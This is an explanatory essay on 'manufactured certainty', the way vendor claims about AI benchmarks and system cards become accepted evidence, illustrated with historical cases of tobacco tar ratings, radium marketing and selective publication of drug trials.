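# Manufactured certainty: how vendor claims about AI become accepted evidence

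## What is manufactured certainty?

Manufactured certainty is more confidence in a claim than the evidence supports, caused by how an interested party selected, presented or spread that evidence. The idea comes from the history and philosophy of science, where scholars have studied how tobacco companies, drug makers and other industries shaped what the public accepted as fact. Companies that develop artificial intelligence produce much of the evidence about it. They run tests, choose which results to publish, and write the documents and press statements that journalists, researchers and governments cite.

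In a hypothetical case, a company announces that its new model solved 90% of the problems in a programming test. A footnote explains that the model had ten attempts at each problem, and that a problem counted as solved if any attempt worked. With a single attempt, the model solved 60%. A news site reports the 90% and leaves out the footnote. A government paper then cites the news site and states that AI can do 90% of programming tasks. The claim no longer mentions the company or the ten attempts, and "problems in this test" has become "programming tasks". The company's own statement was accurate, but the company chose to put the 90% in the headline and the 60% in the footnote.

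Real figures are also presented without the assumptions they depend on, and not only by companies. In 2024 the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a British think tank, wrote that the UK "stands to gain £40 billion per year" in public-sector productivity by embracing AI. In *False Certainty*, the newsletter writer daverog traced the number to what appeared to be an assumption that AI would replace a large part of the public workforce by 2029, at a twentieth of the cost. Someone who rejects that assumption has little reason to accept the £40 billion figure, but the headline sentence doesn't mention the assumption.

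### How people make ignorance

Agnotology is the study of how ignorance and doubt arise and persist, often through the efforts of people who stand to benefit from them. *Agnotology* (Proctor and Schiebinger, 2008) collected the essays that introduced many readers to the field. In the opening chapter, Robert Proctor, a historian of science, remarks that philosophers have a whole discipline for studying knowledge but hardly a word for the lack of it. He then divides ignorance into three kinds.

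Proctor describes three kinds of ignorance. The first is a native state, what nobody knows yet, which scientists welcome because it gives them questions to study. The second comes from selective attention, since what people pass over while looking elsewhere can stay lost. Proctor's example comes from Londa Schiebinger's work on colonial botany. European ships brought home the potato and quinine, but left behind the plants that women in the colonies used to prevent or end pregnancies, because European governments wanted larger populations. Perhaps nobody ever decided to suppress that knowledge. The third kind is ignorance that someone produces on purpose, and Proctor's main case is the tobacco industry's campaign of doubt about smoking and disease.

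He does not think all ignorance is bad (privacy law deliberately limits what governments know), and he admits that the line between deliberate and inadvertent neglect is often unclear. It is unclear in AI too. Suppose one company never tested its model in Swahili, while a rival tested its own, got a poor result and kept quiet. A customer in Nairobi couldn't tell which company was inattentive and which was hiding something, because neither brochure reports a Swahili result.

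Most work in agnotology concerns manufactured doubt, in which an interested party makes well-supported findings look unsettled. *The science of spin* (Goldberg and Vandenberg, 2021) identified 28 tactics across five groups: the tobacco, coal and sugar industries, the pesticide maker Syngenta, and the scientists around the Marshall Institute, a think tank that played down global warming. All five groups attacked the design of unwelcome studies, recruited reputable supporters, misrepresented data, used exaggerated or absolute language, and sought influence over government. Only the first of these tactics mainly serves to create doubt. The other four are just as useful to a company that wants the public to believe in its product. Proctor notes in passing that tobacco companies sometimes produced "false knowledge" as well as ignorance, and *The Science for Profit Model*, a catalogue of corporate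 strategies for influencing science, has a heading for manufacturing trust in industry.

### The definition

Manufactured certainty, then, is manufactured doubt run in reverse. The phrase has no settled definition in the literature. The philosopher Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, uses it for "the impression of certainty over issues that are actually contested". The sense adopted here is a little wider, since a claim can outrun its evidence before anyone has contested it. Often nobody outside the company has had the chance. Three conditions must hold together:

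1. The claim comes from a source with an interest in its acceptance.
2. People downstream, such as journalists, researchers or officials, hold the claim with more confidence than the evidence supports.
3. The gap comes from the way the evidence was selected, presented or repeated.

The second condition compares confidence in a claim with the evidence for it. People can be more confident in a claim than the evidence at the time justifies, even if the claim later turns out to be correct.

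That condition also raises a difficulty, as Leefmann's own example shows. Doctors once widely prescribed certain heart drugs because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats. The manufacturers had helped bring about a consensus among experts that suppressing those heartbeats was good enough evidence of benefit. A later trial found that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo. On one account, research is biased when researchers make false claims about how strongly the data support a hypothesis. Leefmann objects that any such account needs a prior standard of support, and in this case the companies had helped set the standard. The studies met that standard, which was what the regulator had asked for.

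*Agnotological Challenges* (Carrier, 2017) offers a way to judge what "the evidence supports". Carrier compares the conclusions that a study's design can support with those that the researchers draw or hint at, and calls a hidden mismatch between them "false advertising". The early drug trials could detect a change in heartbeat, but doctors and patients wanted to know about survival. We can see this mismatch without deciding which standard a regulator should have accepted. The test will not settle every case, because experts can honestly disagree about what a study can detect, and where they do, the charge of manufactured certainty is also open to dispute. Carrier's 2017 abstract mentions "maintaining unjustified agreement" as one result of such ploys, but *Identifying agnotological ploys* (Carrier, 2018) concentrates on unjustified dissent, as does most of the field.

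### Where the evidence about AI comes from

A vendor is a company that develops or sells the AI system a claim is about. The evidence base is the studies, reports and figures that policymakers and researchers cite to make decisions or support arguments. Vendors' claims enter it largely through benchmarks and system cards, which third-party evaluations help check.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. It might consist of several hundred exam questions and an answer key. The score depends partly on the model, but also on how many attempts it gets, whether it can search the web, how the testers word their instructions, how much computing power they use, and who does the marking. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that people take it to measure. For example, a high score on multiple-choice law questions shows that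 a model can pick the right answers to such questions, but it may not show that the model can advise a client.

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report the results of its capability and safety tests. It looks like a technical report and may include unflattering results or outsiders' findings, but the company decides what goes in. This allows selective reporting, which means publishing the favourable results from a larger set without saying how large the set was. If a vendor compares its model with an equally good rival on 20 benchmarks, chance alone will put its model ahead on about ten. A table of only those ten would show the vendor's model winning every comparison, even though every number in it was correct.

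A third-party evaluation is a test of a model by a body other than its developer, such as a university group or a government institute. The tester may still rely on the developer for access or money, so a third-party evaluation is not necessarily independent. To judge independence, readers need the result's provenance, which is the record of who produced it and with what access, funding and test settings. In the example of the programming test, this record was lost step by step.

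### Lying, hype, error and justified confidence

Manufactured certainty does not require a false statement, such as a published score that a model never achieved. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) describes two ways an industry can mislead people with genuine findings. In selective sharing, it promotes independent research that suits it. In biased production, it pays for research and publishes only the results it likes. An AI vendor is sharing selectively when it advertises only the outside rankings it tops.

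Hype is promotion meant to excite people, and it is usually too vague to test. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings on AI, quotes an OpenAI marketing line from 2025 that compared using its model to "chatting with a helpful friend with PhD-level intelligence". It is hard to think of an experiment that would refute this comparison, but it contributes to manufactured certainty when a policy paper reports as a finding that AI has reached doctoral level. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes a slower kind of hype about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work. Deep hype promises that civilisation will be transformed at some undefined date, so nobody can check the promise now. It differs from manufactured certainty because it depends on uncertainty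 instead of hiding it.

Manufactured certainty differs from honest error. Engineers may discover after publication that some of the test questions were in the model's training data, so the score partly measured memory. The mistake is an honest error if they disclose it and correct the figure, but it stops being one if the sales department keeps using the old figure for another year.

Confidence in a vendor's claim is sometimes justified. When a model writes a mathematical proof and a proof-checking program verifies every step, anyone can run the check again, and the company's commercial interest has no bearing on whether the theorem holds. The same goes for results that other people replicate and abilities that users can see for themselves every day. The fact that a claim comes from a vendor is a reason to ask for evidence, but not a reason to keep doubting the claim once the evidence is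 there.

### Does it require intent?

The word "manufactured" suggests intent. Goldberg and Vandenberg include intent in their definition of manufactured doubt, which they describe as "the deliberate alteration and misrepresentation of knowable facts and empirical evidence" in the service of an agenda. One reason to include it is that a definition without intent puts the scheming executive and the proud engineer in the same category, which seems unfair to the engineer.

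An organisation's intent is hard to establish. Goldberg and Vandenberg concede that they could not always determine what an organisation intended and had to rely on the wording of their sources, even though their cases were well documented and included the tobacco industry, whose internal papers are public. Outsiders rarely have comparable evidence about an AI company. In *On the Harms of Agnotological Practices and How to Address Them*, the philosopher Inmaculada de Melo-Martín notes that many people find bad faith an apt criterion, but argues that it is harder to identify reliably than it appears. Carrier designed his test to work without knowledge of motives. Leefmann allows that practical interests may bias research unconsciously.

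The definition above therefore requires an interest in the outcome but not an intent to deceive. Interest is enough to explain why the omissions all point the same way. Suppose a researcher reports the best of several runs because it was the one where everything worked, a colleague picks the clearest chart, and a press officer cuts a caveat to save space. Each has a respectable reason and none means to deceive anyone, but every choice has favoured the company, and choices that hurt it would have met resistance. Among people with no stake in the outcome, one would expect more of the slips to cancel out. Intent still matters a great deal for blame and in court, but much less to an official deciding how far to trust a number.

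### How scholars have applied these ideas to AI

Writers on AI policy have mostly worried about manufactured doubt. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), argue that an industry facing regulation has an interest in polluting the evidence base to deny risks and delay action. They ask readers to guess which quotations come from recent AI debates and which from defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels. Ray and Nolan, in *Artificial ignorance* (2025), add that private funding and the growing reliance on machine learning make scientific work in general more opaque, and that traditional oversight cannot keep up.

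Alondra Nelson, a scholar at the Institute for Advanced Study who led the White House science office for a time under President Biden, calls the AI version "algorithmic agnotology." In the abstract for Tech Policy Lab's *Distinguished Lecture with Alondra Nelson* (2025), the term covers the ways AI companies come to know far more than everyone else, including selective transparency and presenting a system's limitations as mysterious. The abstract for Harvard University's *The 2026 History of Science Frederick A. Jakobiec Public Lecture* (2026) distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which more research could remove, from stochastic uncertainty, which is irreducible. Nelson accuses companies of blurring the two, so that a decision to keep something secret looks like a fact about the technology.

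A chatbot, for example, usually picks its words partly at random, so nobody can predict exactly how it will phrase its next answer. But anyone with access can estimate how often it gives dangerous medical advice by asking it ten thousand medical questions, and the developer may well have done so. A company that responds to a question about that rate by saying that neural networks are unpredictable has not answered the question. Developers cannot explain much of what goes on inside their models, however, so this criticism is fair only where a company knew the answer or could have found it out at reasonable cost. In *A Conversation with Dr. Alondra Nelson on AI and Democracy* (Hendrix, 2025), Nelson mentioned a paper with some thirty co-authors on how to build an independent system for detecting flaws in general-purpose AI. Such a system would make it easier to establish what a company knew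 or could have found out.

Nelson writes about what companies know and withhold, while manufactured certainty concerns what other people come to believe because of what companies release. Selective transparency involves both. If a vendor publishes nine good results and withholds a bad one, its readers don't know about the bad result and are too confident because of the good ones.

*Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) comes closest to this topic. It examines 31 English-language texts on AI, mostly from the year after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Thirteen were by enthusiasts, ten by "catastrophists" who fear disaster, and five by critics of both camps; the other three mixed several views. Four themes recurred. Commentators compared human and machine intelligence as if they were the same sort of thing. They wrote of AI as an agent,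 which obscured the people who build it. Many took a particular economic order for granted. Commentators also described time as rushing towards a single known future.

Certainty comes up mainly in that last theme. The paper cites predictions of AGI within four to five years by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and within two to three by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. It argues that such timelines present an open scientific question as settled and leave less room for democratic choice, since citizens who face a fixed and imminent future can only react to it. Another example is Devin, an AI system for software engineering, which was described as a "quantum leap advance" after a demonstration in March 2024, before the demonstration had been checked. Allegations that it was faked followed a month later.

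Their study is limited evidence of manufactured certainty. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues chose texts for their prominence, so the themes show how some influential people talked, but the method cannot measure how far readers believed them. Many of the commentators were not vendors, and some were vendors' fiercest opponents. The technical argument has also held up poorly. The researchers judged the fast timelines poorly founded partly because models of GPT-4's generation struggled with arithmetic and unfamiliar problems, but AI has since improved far more quickly than they allowed for. They were more confident about what scaling could not do than the evidence justified. The political argument does not depend on the technical one, since even an accurate forecast of when AGI will arrive would not settle what a government should do about it.

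## How did tobacco and radium companies create confidence in their products?

Tobacco and radium companies both relied heavily on true statements to create confidence in their products. Tobacco companies appear in almost every study of manufactured doubt, but for about forty years they also sold cigarettes with the help of a number that a US government agency had approved, the tar yield. The number was accurate in the sense that any laboratory following the official procedure would get roughly the same figure. Smokers wrongly took a low tar yield to mean a less dangerous cigarette. Half a century earlier, American radium companies had sold a substance with real scientific standing to people whom it then poisoned.

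### The campaign of doubt

In 1953 the heads of the largest American cigarette companies met to plan a joint response to studies linking smoking with lung cancer. On 4 January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page newspaper advertisement in which they declared their products harmless and promised to fund research. For the next four decades the industry maintained that the question was still open. A senior Philip Morris executive later said that the strategy gave smokers "a psychological crutch and a self-rationale to continue smoking", according to court findings quoted in the Department of Justice's brief in *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States* (2010). A 1969 memo from another company, Brown & Williamson, described doubt as "our product".

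Tobacco companies that denied that smoking causes disease couldn't easily advertise a safer cigarette, because calling one cigarette safer would concede that others were dangerous. The National Cancer Institute's *Smoking and Tobacco Control Monograph No. 13* (2001), a book-length review of low-tar cigarettes, gives this as a reason companies never marketed a cigarette proven to be less harmful, although their internal papers described promising filters and tobacco treatments. The companies needed to reassure smokers without making a health claim, and a tar figure let them do that.

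### How the machine smoked a cigarette

Researchers in the 1950s produced cancers in mice by painting tobacco tar on their backs, and health officials reasonably inferred that cigarettes delivering less tar would kill fewer people. Manufacturers began to advertise tar figures, which each company measured in its own way. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive advertising, persuaded them to stop in 1960. In 1966 it began allowing companies to print tar and nicotine figures if they came from one standard test, the Cambridge Filter method, and the advertisement made no health claims.

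Harold Pillsbury, who worked in the Commission's cigarette laboratory from its start, described the test in *Review of the Federal Trade Commission Method for Determining Cigarette Tar and Nicotine Yield* (1996). It ran as follows:

1. A firm bought two packs of each variety in each of 50 places around the country and mailed them to the laboratory. Staff picked cigarettes at random and kept them for at least a day at a fixed temperature and humidity.
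2. A machine drew a 35-millilitre puff from each cigarette over two seconds, and repeated this once a minute.
3. The puffs continued until the cigarette had burned down to 23 millimetres, or to 3 millimetres from the paper overwrap around the filter if that left a longer butt. At that point the cigarette burned through a string, which tripped a switch.
4. The smoke passed through a filter pad. After five cigarettes, staff weighed the holder with its pad and divided the gain in weight by five.
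5. They subtracted the water and the nicotine, and called the rest tar. The official rating averaged 100 cigarettes, rounded to the nearest milligram.

Pillsbury asked Ogg, the government tobacco chemist who wrote the method, how he had chosen the settings. Ogg had ridden trains and sat in meetings with a stopwatch in his pocket, timing people as they smoked. One man lit a cigarette, opened his newspaper and never took another puff, while another puffed constantly in the middle of an argument. Ogg concluded that there was no average smoker and chose settings that seemed sensible. He based the butt length on stubs he measured from ashtrays in hotels and restaurants. Years later it emerged that researchers at the American Tobacco Company had proposed the same puff in 1936 and had chosen it arbitrarily.

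According to FTC official C. Lee Peeler in *Cigarette Testing and the Federal Trade Commission*, the agency announced in 1967 that the test did not measure what any human smoker inhaled. It let smokers compare cigarettes, since someone would take in half as much tar from a 10-milligram cigarette as from a 20-milligram one if he smoked both in the same way.

### Holes in the filter

Manufacturers designed low-tar cigarettes that were easy to smoke differently from regular ones, and smokers did so. The main innovation was filter ventilation, one or more rings of tiny holes in the filter, usually 11 to 15 millimetres from the mouth end. When the testing machine puffed, air came in through the holes and diluted the smoke. If 40% of a puff was air from the holes, only 60% had come through the burning tobacco, and the tar reading fell accordingly. A manufacturer could lower the reading further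 with more or larger holes.

A smoker could make up for the dilution by taking a larger puff. If a fraction *d* of each puff is air, a puff of volume *V* contains (1 − *d*)*V* of smoke, so a smoker would need a puff of 35/(1 − *d*) millilitres to get as much smoke as from an undiluted 35-millilitre puff. The National Cancer Institute gives the results for four American brands.

| Cigarette | Air from the holes | Puff needed to match 35 ml of undiluted smoke |
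|---|---|---|
| Marlboro Full Flavor | 13% | 40 ml |
| Marlboro Light | 23% | 45 ml |
| Virginia Slims Light 100 | 40% | 58 ml |
| Carlton 100 | 83% | 206 ml |

For a Marlboro Light, the extra effort is trivial. Across 32 studies, smokers already took puffs averaging 43 millilitres, with about 34 seconds between puffs compared with the machine's 58. Those averages imply about twice the machine's volume per minute. The formula probably also overstates the effort, because less air comes through the holes when a smoker draws harder.

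Smokers don't take 206-millilitre puffs, so a Carlton smoker had to compensate in other ways, such as taking more puffs or covering the holes with lips or fingers. The testing machine's holder left the holes open, but a person could cover them without noticing. In each of two Philip Morris studies, one smoker drew nearly 1,400 millilitres from a single Carlton, almost five times the volume expected from the official test. These results show how much the cigarette could deliver, but two smokers are too few to establish an average.

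Smokers were addicted to nicotine, so they compensated by adjusting their smoking until they got enough of it. Since smoke contains tar and nicotine in a fairly constant ratio, they got their usual tar as well. The tobacco in low-yield brands also contained plenty of nicotine. American cigarettes contained 10.2 milligrams on average, and the brands with the lowest official yield, 0.1 milligrams, contained between 8.7 and 11.2. Player's Extra Light had the most nicotine in its tobacco of the Canadian brands in the same study.

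Some design changes affected the machine's reading without affecting the smoker. A longer overwrap made the machine stop sooner, but a person could still smoke the tobacco under it.

The companies understood much of this early. In a 1961 memo, Philip Morris anticipated that smokers would try to maintain their nicotine intake, and a company study in 1975 found that people got as much tar and nicotine from Marlboro Lights as from ordinary Marlboros. In 1978 an industry scientist named Creighton observed that ventilated filters offered a "marketing opportunity" because a cigarette could deliver less to the testing machine than to the smoker. Between 1968 and 1997, the sales-weighted average official tar yield of American cigarettes fell from 21.6 to 12.0 milligrams.

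### How the numbers gained official standing

The Commission opened its own laboratory in 1967 and reported the results to Congress. Senator Warren Magnuson, who had asked for the reports, said that encouraging smokers to switch to low-tar brands would improve the nation's health. In 1970 the Commission proposed to require tar figures in advertisements, but dropped the plan when eight manufacturers agreed to print them voluntarily. From then on, cigarette advertisements carried a government test result, measured "by FTC method". Brand names also reflected tar yield, with the industry generally calling a cigarette "light" if it yielded between about 7 and 15 milligrams of tar and "ultra-light" if it yielded less.

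In 1987 the Commission closed its laboratory, mainly to save money, and a laboratory run by the Tobacco Institute took over most of the testing. The companies sent the results to the Commission, which published them. The Tobacco Institute also spoke publicly for the industry, and for years it had issued press releases denying that smoking caused disease. Pillsbury inspected the laboratory without warning and checked its data, and there is no sign that anyone there cheated. The staff had no need to cheat, because honest testing already produced the low numbers the industry wanted.

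The companies did object to the test when a competitor gained from it. In 1981 Brown & Williamson's new Barclay cigarette received a rating of 1 milligram of tar. Its rivals complained that Barclay's air channels stayed open in the machine but collapsed between a smoker's lips. The FTC agreed, revoked the rating and put the true figure at between 3 and 7 milligrams. When the FTC then asked whether compensation undermined the whole system, Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and American Brands replied that compensation was irrelevant to the testing method. Brown & Williamson was by then in court over its Barclay advertisements, and it argued that the FTC's system was so flawed that it was deceptive. The judge rejected the argument, partly because nobody had shown that a better test was feasible.

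### How the claim fell apart

By the 1990s the Commission doubted its own method and asked for scientific help. The resulting monograph, published in 2001, found no public-health benefit from fifty years of changes in cigarette design. It concluded that smokers who chose to switch brands appeared to make up for all of the missing nicotine. Smokers could learn little from the official yields about how much tar they would get from a cigarette. They could not even reliably use the yields to tell which of two brands would deliver more, which was the comparison the Commission had offered in 1967.

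Several studies in different populations had found less lung cancer among smokers of filtered and low-tar cigarettes, and according to the monograph, one bad analysis could not account for all of these findings. But people who chose low-tar brands were often worried about their health, and may have been more likely to quit or cut down later. Many studies also compared people who smoked the same number of cigarettes a day, which hides the harm if switching to a weaker brand leads people to smoke more. Tar yields fell steeply between two large American Cancer Society studies begun more than twenty years apart, yet smokers' lung cancer risk rose, even after allowing for how much and how long they had smoked. That rise is hard to reconcile with a benefit from lower tar. The monograph leaves open whether people who had only ever smoked low-yield cigarettes might fare differently.

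Officials had helped to spread the mistake by recommending low-tar cigarettes in good faith, having underestimated both addiction and the skill of cigarette engineers. The companies, however, had tested their products on people. In 2006, after a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler of the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that they had known for decades that low-tar cigarettes offered no meaningful reduction in risk, and had marketed them to keep worried smokers from quitting. Her *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* banned "light", "low tar", "mild" and similar words, and required the companies to publish corrections. An appeals court upheld the finding of fraud in 2009.

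R.J. Reynolds (2010) asked the Supreme Court to intervene, arguing that "light" and "low tar" had "undisputedly accurately summarized" the machine's readings. The company was right about the readings. But the method could only compare cigarettes in a machine, while the advertising invited people to draw conclusions about their lungs, which is a clear mismatch by Carrier's test. The appeals court had also noted that the case did not rest on the words alone. Kessler had found a long and sophisticated campaign to present light brands as less harmful.

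The Commission withdrew its 1966 guidance in November 2008 (Federal Register, 2008). Of the 36 comments it received on the plan, 27 were in favour. The four major manufacturers opposed it, and Philip Morris warned that without a standard test, companies would go back to advertising figures that nobody could compare. That was a real danger, since it had happened in the 1950s, but a standard test is of little use to smokers if it doesn't show which brand will give them less tar. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour* described the decision as removing the agency's "apparent imprimatur" from cigarette advertisements after 42 years. The corrective advertisements that Kessler ordered did not run until 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*, and a later order put signs in around 200,000 shops until June 2025.

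### Selling radium as science

Marie and Pierre Curie announced the discovery of radium in 1898. It glowed, gave off heat and could destroy tumours. Newspapers soon claimed it would cure everything from cancer to wife-beating, according to *Substance of the sun*, a dissertation on American radium medicines.

Standard Chemical of Pittsburgh, which Joseph Flannery founded in 1911, did the most to turn radium into an American product. Maria Rentetzi's *The Radium Industry in the United States* (2022), a chapter of the book *Seduced by Radium*, traces the company's rise. Flannery's first motive was his sister's cancer. When he took her to Europe for treatment, he found that radium was scarce and tightly controlled, so he set out to produce it on an industrial scale in the United States. A gram took at least 500 tons of Colorado ore and sold for $120,000 or more. At first there was hardly anyone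 in the country to buy it, so Flannery also had to create a market.

He did it by making the company look and behave like a scientific institution. Its headquarters housed a research laboratory with fifteen chemists. It made films of its operations, placed newsreels and newspaper advertisements, and had its own journal, *Radium*, which sometimes carried a picture of the headquarters on the back cover. The company wrote about radium in sober medical language and avoided the older talk of magic. Much of the science was real. The chemists had solved a hard refining problem, and surgeons did use radium against cancer, with some success.

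The company also used scientific authority to promote products outside the scientist's expertise. In 1911 it paid Bertram Boltwood, a Yale professor of radiochemistry, $2,500 a year for advice on extraction. Boltwood improved the process, but the company also used his name to promote non-medical products, starting with radium fertilisers, and pressed him for commercially sensitive information about colleagues in Europe. He ended the arrangement at the end of the year. His expertise in extracting radium from ore was no evidence that radium helped crops, but his name was still useful for selling fertiliser. Drug companies later used the names of eminent doctors in a similar way.

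Flannery's own language shows how confidence in radium spread. In 1915 he declared that "it is now conceded that radium has a definite place in therapy", without saying who had conceded it. He cited its use for cancer and skin growths, which some evidence supported, and then said it was finding considerable use in internal medicine, for which there was much less evidence. A year earlier, the government had tried to reserve radium-bearing land for public use. Howard Kelly, a surgeon who supported the plan, had treated a congressman's enormous tumour with radium. The congressman died, and Flannery, whose company sold radium for treating tumours, publicly blamed Kelly.

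The plan failed in Congress. Robert Abbe, a New York surgeon who supported it, had warned that open sale would put radium in the hands of doctors who did not know how to use it and create "a fool's paradise". Standard Chemical came to dominate the trade. Its staff were already burning their thumbs and forefingers by handling tubes of radium. The company introduced forceps in 1914 but took about seven more years to add lead shielding for the body, though nobody then knew much about the long-term effects of radiation.

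It is hard to say how much of the enthusiasm the marketing caused. In his review, *Maria Rentetzi, Seduced by Radium*, the historian Robert Bud praises the book's account of radium as a "scientific" brand but regrets that it leaves out comparable crazes of the time, such as the one for vitamins. Americans in the 1920s bought many products that sounded scientific, and the press had praised radium before Standard Chemical existed. The company started with an eager public and added a supply of radium, a scientific image and a successful campaign against government control.

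### Certified radioactive water

By the 1920s hundreds of thousands of Americans had bought radium tonics, creams and gadgets, mostly from small patent-medicine firms. Some of these products contained little or no radium, so customers had a reason to ask for proof that it was there. A New Jersey firm sold Radithor, a bottled water with radium dissolved in it, as "Certified Radioactive Water". The description was true, and anyone with the right instrument could confirm it.

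Proof that the water was radioactive did not show that drinking it would do buyers any good. People assumed it did because they already believed radium was healthy, so their only remaining worry was fraud. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 encouraged the same confusion because it was aimed largely at false labels, and its loopholes left many radium companies free to trade. Radithor was honestly labelled, but its radium made it more dangerous than a fake would have been. Eben Byers, a wealthy industrialist, drank more than 1,000 bottles of it and died in 1932.

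### The Drinker report

The companies that made luminous watch dials had to reassure their own workers and the state. At the U.S. Radium Corporation in Orange, New Jersey, young women painted the numerals with radium paint and shaped their brushes to a point with their lips. Several developed decaying jaws and severe anaemia. In 1924 the company hired Cecil Drinker, a Harvard physiologist, to investigate. Drinker and two colleagues found radioactive dust throughout the workrooms and abnormal blood in nearly all the workers they tested, and concluded that radium had probably caused the illnesses.

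The company's president, Arthur Roeder, disputed the conclusion and kept the report private. When New Jersey's Department of Labor wanted to know what the Harvard investigators had found, the company gave it an account in which the workers appeared to be in good health. The officials knew that Harvard scientists had carried out a study, but without the full report they had only the company's word for the result. Drinker learned in 1925 how the company had represented the work, and published the full findings that August in the *Journal of Industrial Hygiene*, despite the company's threat to sue.

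With the report suppressed, the evidence against the company came from outside it. Harrison Martland, the chief medical examiner of the surrounding county, tested living and dead dial painters and found radioactivity in their bones and radon in the breath of those still alive. Until then, the company could blame each illness on something else, such as poor dental care or an infection. It was much harder to explain why a former employee was breathing out radon years after she left the factory. Five of the women sued, and the company settled in 1928. According to Bud, the United States was still almost a decade behind Britain in regulating exposure to radiation.

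Each of these cases needed a different check. The tar figures were a real measurement of the wrong thing, so repeating the test in a second laboratory would only have confirmed them, as would rerunning an AI benchmark that measures the wrong ability. Finding the problem required measuring the smokers themselves. In the Standard Chemical and Radithor cases, sound chemistry and some success against tumours gave scientific credibility to tonics that nobody had shown to work. Testing them required a trial of the tonics rather than another check of the chemistry. At U.S. Radium, officials accepted the company's summary in place of the full report. The right study already existed, and they could have found out what was wrong by insisting on reading it.

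## How did drug marketing enter the medical literature, and what reduced it?

To get a new drug approved, an American company has to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about every trial it intends to use in its application, so it can't keep a bad trial from the government the way U.S. Radium kept back the Drinker report. But doctors learn about drugs largely from medical journals, where companies have had much more freedom to decide how to test their products, which results to submit and whose name goes on the article. For years, makers of opioid painkillers also used a short letter that had been written independently of them.

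### The missing antidepressant trials

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files with journal articles for 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004. The files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. They are a good basis for comparison because a company must tell the FDA in advance what it will measure and how it will analyse the data, then give the agency's statisticians the raw data to check. Turner's team searched for an article on each trial and wrote to the manufacturer if they couldn't find one.

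| FDA's verdict on the trial | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A doctor who read every article would have counted 48 successes in 51 trials (94%), while the FDA counted 38 in 74 (51%). Eleven trials were published as positive even though the drug had shown no statistically significant benefit on the outcome chosen in advance. Their articles presented a more favorable result as the main one, and nine left out the original outcome altogether.

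The drugs did beat placebo. Turner's team expressed the benefit as an effect size, which is the difference between the average scores of the drug and placebo groups divided by the standard deviation. The effect size was 0.31 across all 74 trials and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. On a depression scale with a standard deviation of 10 points, that means the drugs beat placebo by about three points across all the trials and about four in the journals.

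The 51% in the FDA's files is about what one would expect for drugs that work modestly. A typical trial had about 150 patients. If the true effect is 0.31 and half the patients take the drug, a trial of that size will reach statistical significance only about half the time. The journals made these drugs appear to succeed in almost every trial.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies and authors had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. They could count the missing trials only because the FDA had a complete list. Counting an AI company's unpublished test results would require a similar list.

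### Favouring a drug without inventing anything

A company can also design a trial to favor its drug before it starts, even if every number it later reports is accurate. A company with a new painkiller can test it against a placebo, although doctors want to know whether it beats the painkiller they already prescribe. If the company does compare the two, it can give the older drug at a low dose, which makes the new one look stronger, or at a high dose, which causes more side effects and makes the new one look gentler. It can recruit healthy people in their forties to test a drug that mostly old and ill people will take. It can end the trial after six weeks, before slow harms show up, or measure something quicker than survival, as the makers of the heart-rhythm drugs did.

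The philosopher Sergio Sismondo lists such choices in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, and notes that Merck used most of them at least once in its published trials of rofecoxib, the painkiller it sold as Vioxx.

Even the definition of an outcome can change a trial's result. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions of bleeding. The treatment cut the odds of bleeding by 77% under one definition and by 6% under another, and the smaller reduction could easily have been due to chance. The reanalysis did not suggest that the original researchers had picked a definition to get a better result, but it does show how much they could have gained by doing so.

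The Cochrane Collaboration, a network that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, reviewed 48 papers on whether study results differ by sponsor. According to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*, the review found that industry-sponsored studies were more likely than others to report that a drug or device worked, less likely to find harms, and more likely to conclude that the treatment was beneficial. A 2017 update drew on 75 papers.

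A gap like this also has an innocent explanation. Companies fund drugs they have reason to think will work, so their trials ought to succeed more often than those of a public funder testing something doubtful. The Cochrane comparison does not separate the effect of good bets from that of favourable design. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* has the same limitation. It found that 92% of trials funded by industry alone favoured the sponsor's product, against 80% of those with mixed funding. Successful trials also tend to attract more citations, which pushes both figures up.

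### Articles in search of an author

The finished article can be part of the marketing too. Sismondo (2007), in *Ghost Management*, describes what happens in extreme cases:

1. The company pays a contract research firm to run the trial.
2. It analyses the data itself.
3. A professional writer drafts the article.
4. The company invites an academic to be its author.
5. A communications firm steers the article into the best journal it can.

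Sismondo calls this "ghost management" because the hidden work goes well beyond the writing. His article opens with a quotation that describes the purpose of data as "to support, directly or indirectly, the marketing of our product". His examples include an *Annals of Internal Medicine* article that reported on a Vioxx trial but left out some participants' deaths. The article's first author later distanced himself from it.

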